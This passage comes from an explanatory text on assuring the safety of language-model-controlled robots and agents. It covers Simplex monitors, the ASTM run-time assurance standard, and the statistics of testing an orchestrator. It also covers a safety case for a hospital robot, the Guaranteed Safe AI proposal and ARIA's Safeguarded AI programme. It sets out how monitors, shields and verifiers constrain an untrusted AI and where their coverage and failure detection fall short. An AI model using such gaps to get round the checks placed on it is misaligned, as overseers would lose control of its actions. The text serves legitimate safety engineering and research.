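The safety case can then be that the machine stays within its limits whatever the complex controller does, provided that the monitor switches in time and the simple controller works. It does not cover whether the complex controller does its job well. The recovery region resembles the set of safe states that a shield protects, but a shield lets the orchestrator choose again, while a Simplex monitor takes control away from it.

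The monitor has to act early. A robot driving towards stairs at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the robot travels another half metre first, so the monitor must take over at least a metre from the edge. If the reaction takes a full second, that distance grows to a metre and a half, and the robot can't use a landing that is only a metre deep.

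Simplex fits software agents less well than robots, because a robot approaches the stairs gradually, while an office agent can leak a record in a single call that no fallback can undo. For irreversible actions, the monitor has to check the call before it runs. In a case like the knife left within a child's reach, there may be no measurable limit for the monitor to check.

### An aircraft standard for functions that nobody can certify

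ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies this pattern to drones. Aircraft makers normally show that each component is reliable through a strict development process, which ASTM calls design-time assurance. The standard describes run-time assurance as an alternative for any component that has not gone through such a process, which it calls a "complex function". Its examples of complex functions include machine learning and non-deterministic algorithms, so a language model would qualify.

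| Part in the standard | In the hospital robot | Needs assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The language model that picks skills | No |
| Input manager | Checks on the battery gauge and position readings | Yes |
| Safety monitor | The program that compares place and charge with the limits | Yes |
| Switch | The program that passes on one source of commands | Yes |
| Recovery function | A fixed routine that drives back to the dock | Yes |

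The complex function can also be a person. On US Air Force F-16s, an automatic system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. ASTM treats the pilot as the unassured part, because a licence doesn't cover every way people fail.

The ASTM standard distinguishes a trigger threshold, at which the monitor switches to the recovery function, from the outer bounds that the system must never cross. If the robot crosses those bounds, the run-time assurance has failed, whatever the language model did. The designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard also recommends limiting false alarms and preventing rapid switching back and forth.

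A formula defines where the protection applies. If Dᴿ is the set of states from which at least one recovery function works, and Dᴹ is the set in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, then

coverage = Dᴿ ∩ Dᴹ.

The hospital robot's battery model has 18 states, and the robot can get back to the dock from 15 of them. Suppose its monitor finds the robot's position from radio beacons, which the hospital has installed at the dock and on the ward but not in the pharmacy. The monitor then covers 12 states, and the robot can get back to the dock from 11 of those. Since designers must keep the system within the monitor's coverage, the robot is not allowed to deliver medicine until somebody installs a beacon in the pharmacy.

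Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that they will have no impact on the safety of the system. That safety claim follows only within the coverage, and only for dangers that the bounds describe.

The standard also requires engineers to develop the other parts more rigorously when a failure in the complex function would have worse consequences. The 2021 edition lets a manufacturer upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. A hospital could therefore replace its language model without rebuilding the whole safety case, but it would still have to recheck any evidence from sampled tests, such as trials of the recovery routine. ASTM also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

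ASTM lists the 2021 edition of the standard as active. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says that parts may suit manned aircraft and aviation ground systems. The standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, and ASTM warns that the architecture may not fit some uses. The standard provides a method for deriving requirements but doesn't grant approval, and in 2021 there was no accepted official guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

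For ground robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, also focuses on the parts that perform safety functions. It requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That rule could cover a learned monitor, but it may not cover a language model that only proposes skills to a conventional monitor.

### Testing the orchestrator

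A manufacturer might prefer to test the orchestrator directly. If its true failure rate is p per run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the manufacturer needs enough clean runs to push this chance down to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one run fails. One robot making one round a night would need 82 years to complete 30,000 runs. If the hospital replaces the language model every six months, about 165 robots would have to work every night to finish the test before the next replacement, and the test would then have to start again.

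The result also covers only tasks like those in the test. Let q be the bound on the failure rate for such tasks, and u the share of requests in use that are unlike them. Since the test provides no information about the unfamiliar requests, the best bound on the overall failure rate is

(1 − u)q + u.

With q at 1 in 10,000 and u at 1%, the bound is about 1.01%, or roughly 100 times the tested rate. Further tests on familiar tasks would barely change the bound. An orchestrator is useful because it can handle requests that nobody foresaw, so u is unlikely to be zero. An attacker can also deliberately choose requests unlike the tests.

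Someone or something also has to detect the failures. Li and colleagues report that on FailBench, which tests how well vision-language models judge the outcome of a robot's task, the best of 13 detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it recognises. If both shares were 77%, a detector would flag about 6,900 of 30,000 successful runs as failures, which people would have to review. It would also miss 23% of real failures. If it missed them at random, increasing the number of runs to about 39,000 would compensate, but no number of runs would reveal a kind of failure that it always misses.

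Testing can support a claim about completed deliveries even where it can't support one about rare disasters. To claim with 95% confidence that the robot completes at least 95% of its rounds, the hospital needs only 59 successful rounds in a row, about two months of nights.

The safeguards are easier to test than the orchestrator, because engineers can send unsafe calls to the monitor themselves instead of waiting for the language model to make a mistake. At ten seconds each, 30,000 such trials take about three and a half days. For the battery and hygiene rules, engineers can test every case. Three places, six battery levels and a yes-or-no record of waste collection give 36 states, and six skills in each state make 216 cases. The results remain valid when the hospital changes its language model, as long as the sensors and the skills stay the same.

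### A case for the hospital robot

The top claim could be that on night rounds in this hospital, the robot never runs out of power away from the dock and never enters the pharmacy after collecting waste, whatever the language model proposes. The argument would need five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The language model can move the robot only through the six skills | Inspection of the software and its permissions | Another route to the motors |
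| The shield blocks every call that could lead to a violation | A proof, and a test of all 216 cases | An error in the model of the skills |
| The shield has the correct place, charge and waste record | Tests of the sensors against independent measurements | A gauge that reads too high |
| The skills behave as the model assumes | Worst-case bounds, or tests from every starting position | A closed corridor that doubles the battery use |
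| The two rules cover the serious dangers of these rounds | A review with ward staff, and reports of near misses | A danger that nobody listed |

None of these claims is about the quality of the language model's choices. The last claim is the hardest to support, because no proof or test of the existing rules can reveal a missing rule. The hospital can make that claim more plausible by narrowing what the system is used for. A list of the dangers on a fixed night round is easier to defend than a list of the dangers in "help the nurses with whatever they ask".

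There is little published evidence for more ambitious claims. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks carried out by language-model agents. They gave the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine main claims, and each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), extends this kind of argument to very capable AI. It defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. As with plan checkers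 and shields, nobody has to trust the AI that proposes an action or a plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much assurance they give:

- Level 0 has no explicit world model, only assumptions hidden in the system's training.
- Level 1 uses a learned simulator that nobody can inspect.
- Level 2 uses machine learning to generate causal models, which people test against models from science.
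- Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 uses models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The hospital's battery model would be at about level 3, since an engineer can read all 18 states. A neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see next would be at level 1, however accurate it is. Similar scales rank specifications and verifiers. The one for specifications goes up to a complete account of what people want in every context, and the one for verifiers goes from no verifier through testing to proof.

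#### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues against relying on formal proofs for AI safety, because a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as well as those symbols describe it. The dangers people fear most, such as an AI helping to create a pathogen, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in the necessary detail.

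Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most 1 in 100,000, and experts think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound on the probability of harm is then about 1.001%, and a better proof can't bring it below 1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, though where possible it should allow for more than can really happen. For instance, the specification "no confidential record goes to anyone outside the approved list" requires a model of the office agent's outgoing messages, but not of what a supplier would do with a record. "No customer comes to harm" would require a model of the supplier's behavior too. The verifier can also prove the specification for a set of world models. If nobody knows whether a trip will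 use one unit of battery or two, it can check both.

These replies work when people can say in advance how the world might vary. They can also block useful actions, as when the shield that allowed for a closed corridor blocked every trip to the pharmacy. A run-time check that compares observations with the model can catch some of the remaining errors, but only if the sensors pick up the discrepancy before harm occurs. The objection is therefore much stronger against a guarantee for a general assistant than against one for the night round.

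### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK funding body, set out to test the proposal in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

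Much of that plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine-learning research for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models. It also cancelled a second round of applications to physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service, but rapid progress had since disproved the programme's hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

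Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, has turned the programme towards cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting the code in Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

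The change of plan doesn't settle the dispute, because none of these reasons is that adequate world models proved impossible. But they are much easier to build for software, because people designed the environment in which a program runs and can describe it precisely. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

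The revised plan relies on AI agents to write most of the models and proofs, while a small trusted program checks them. As that work grows, Ammann expects that people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. As the tools mature, the programme plans to move on to physical systems. Some of these would combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, as in the Simplex architecture.
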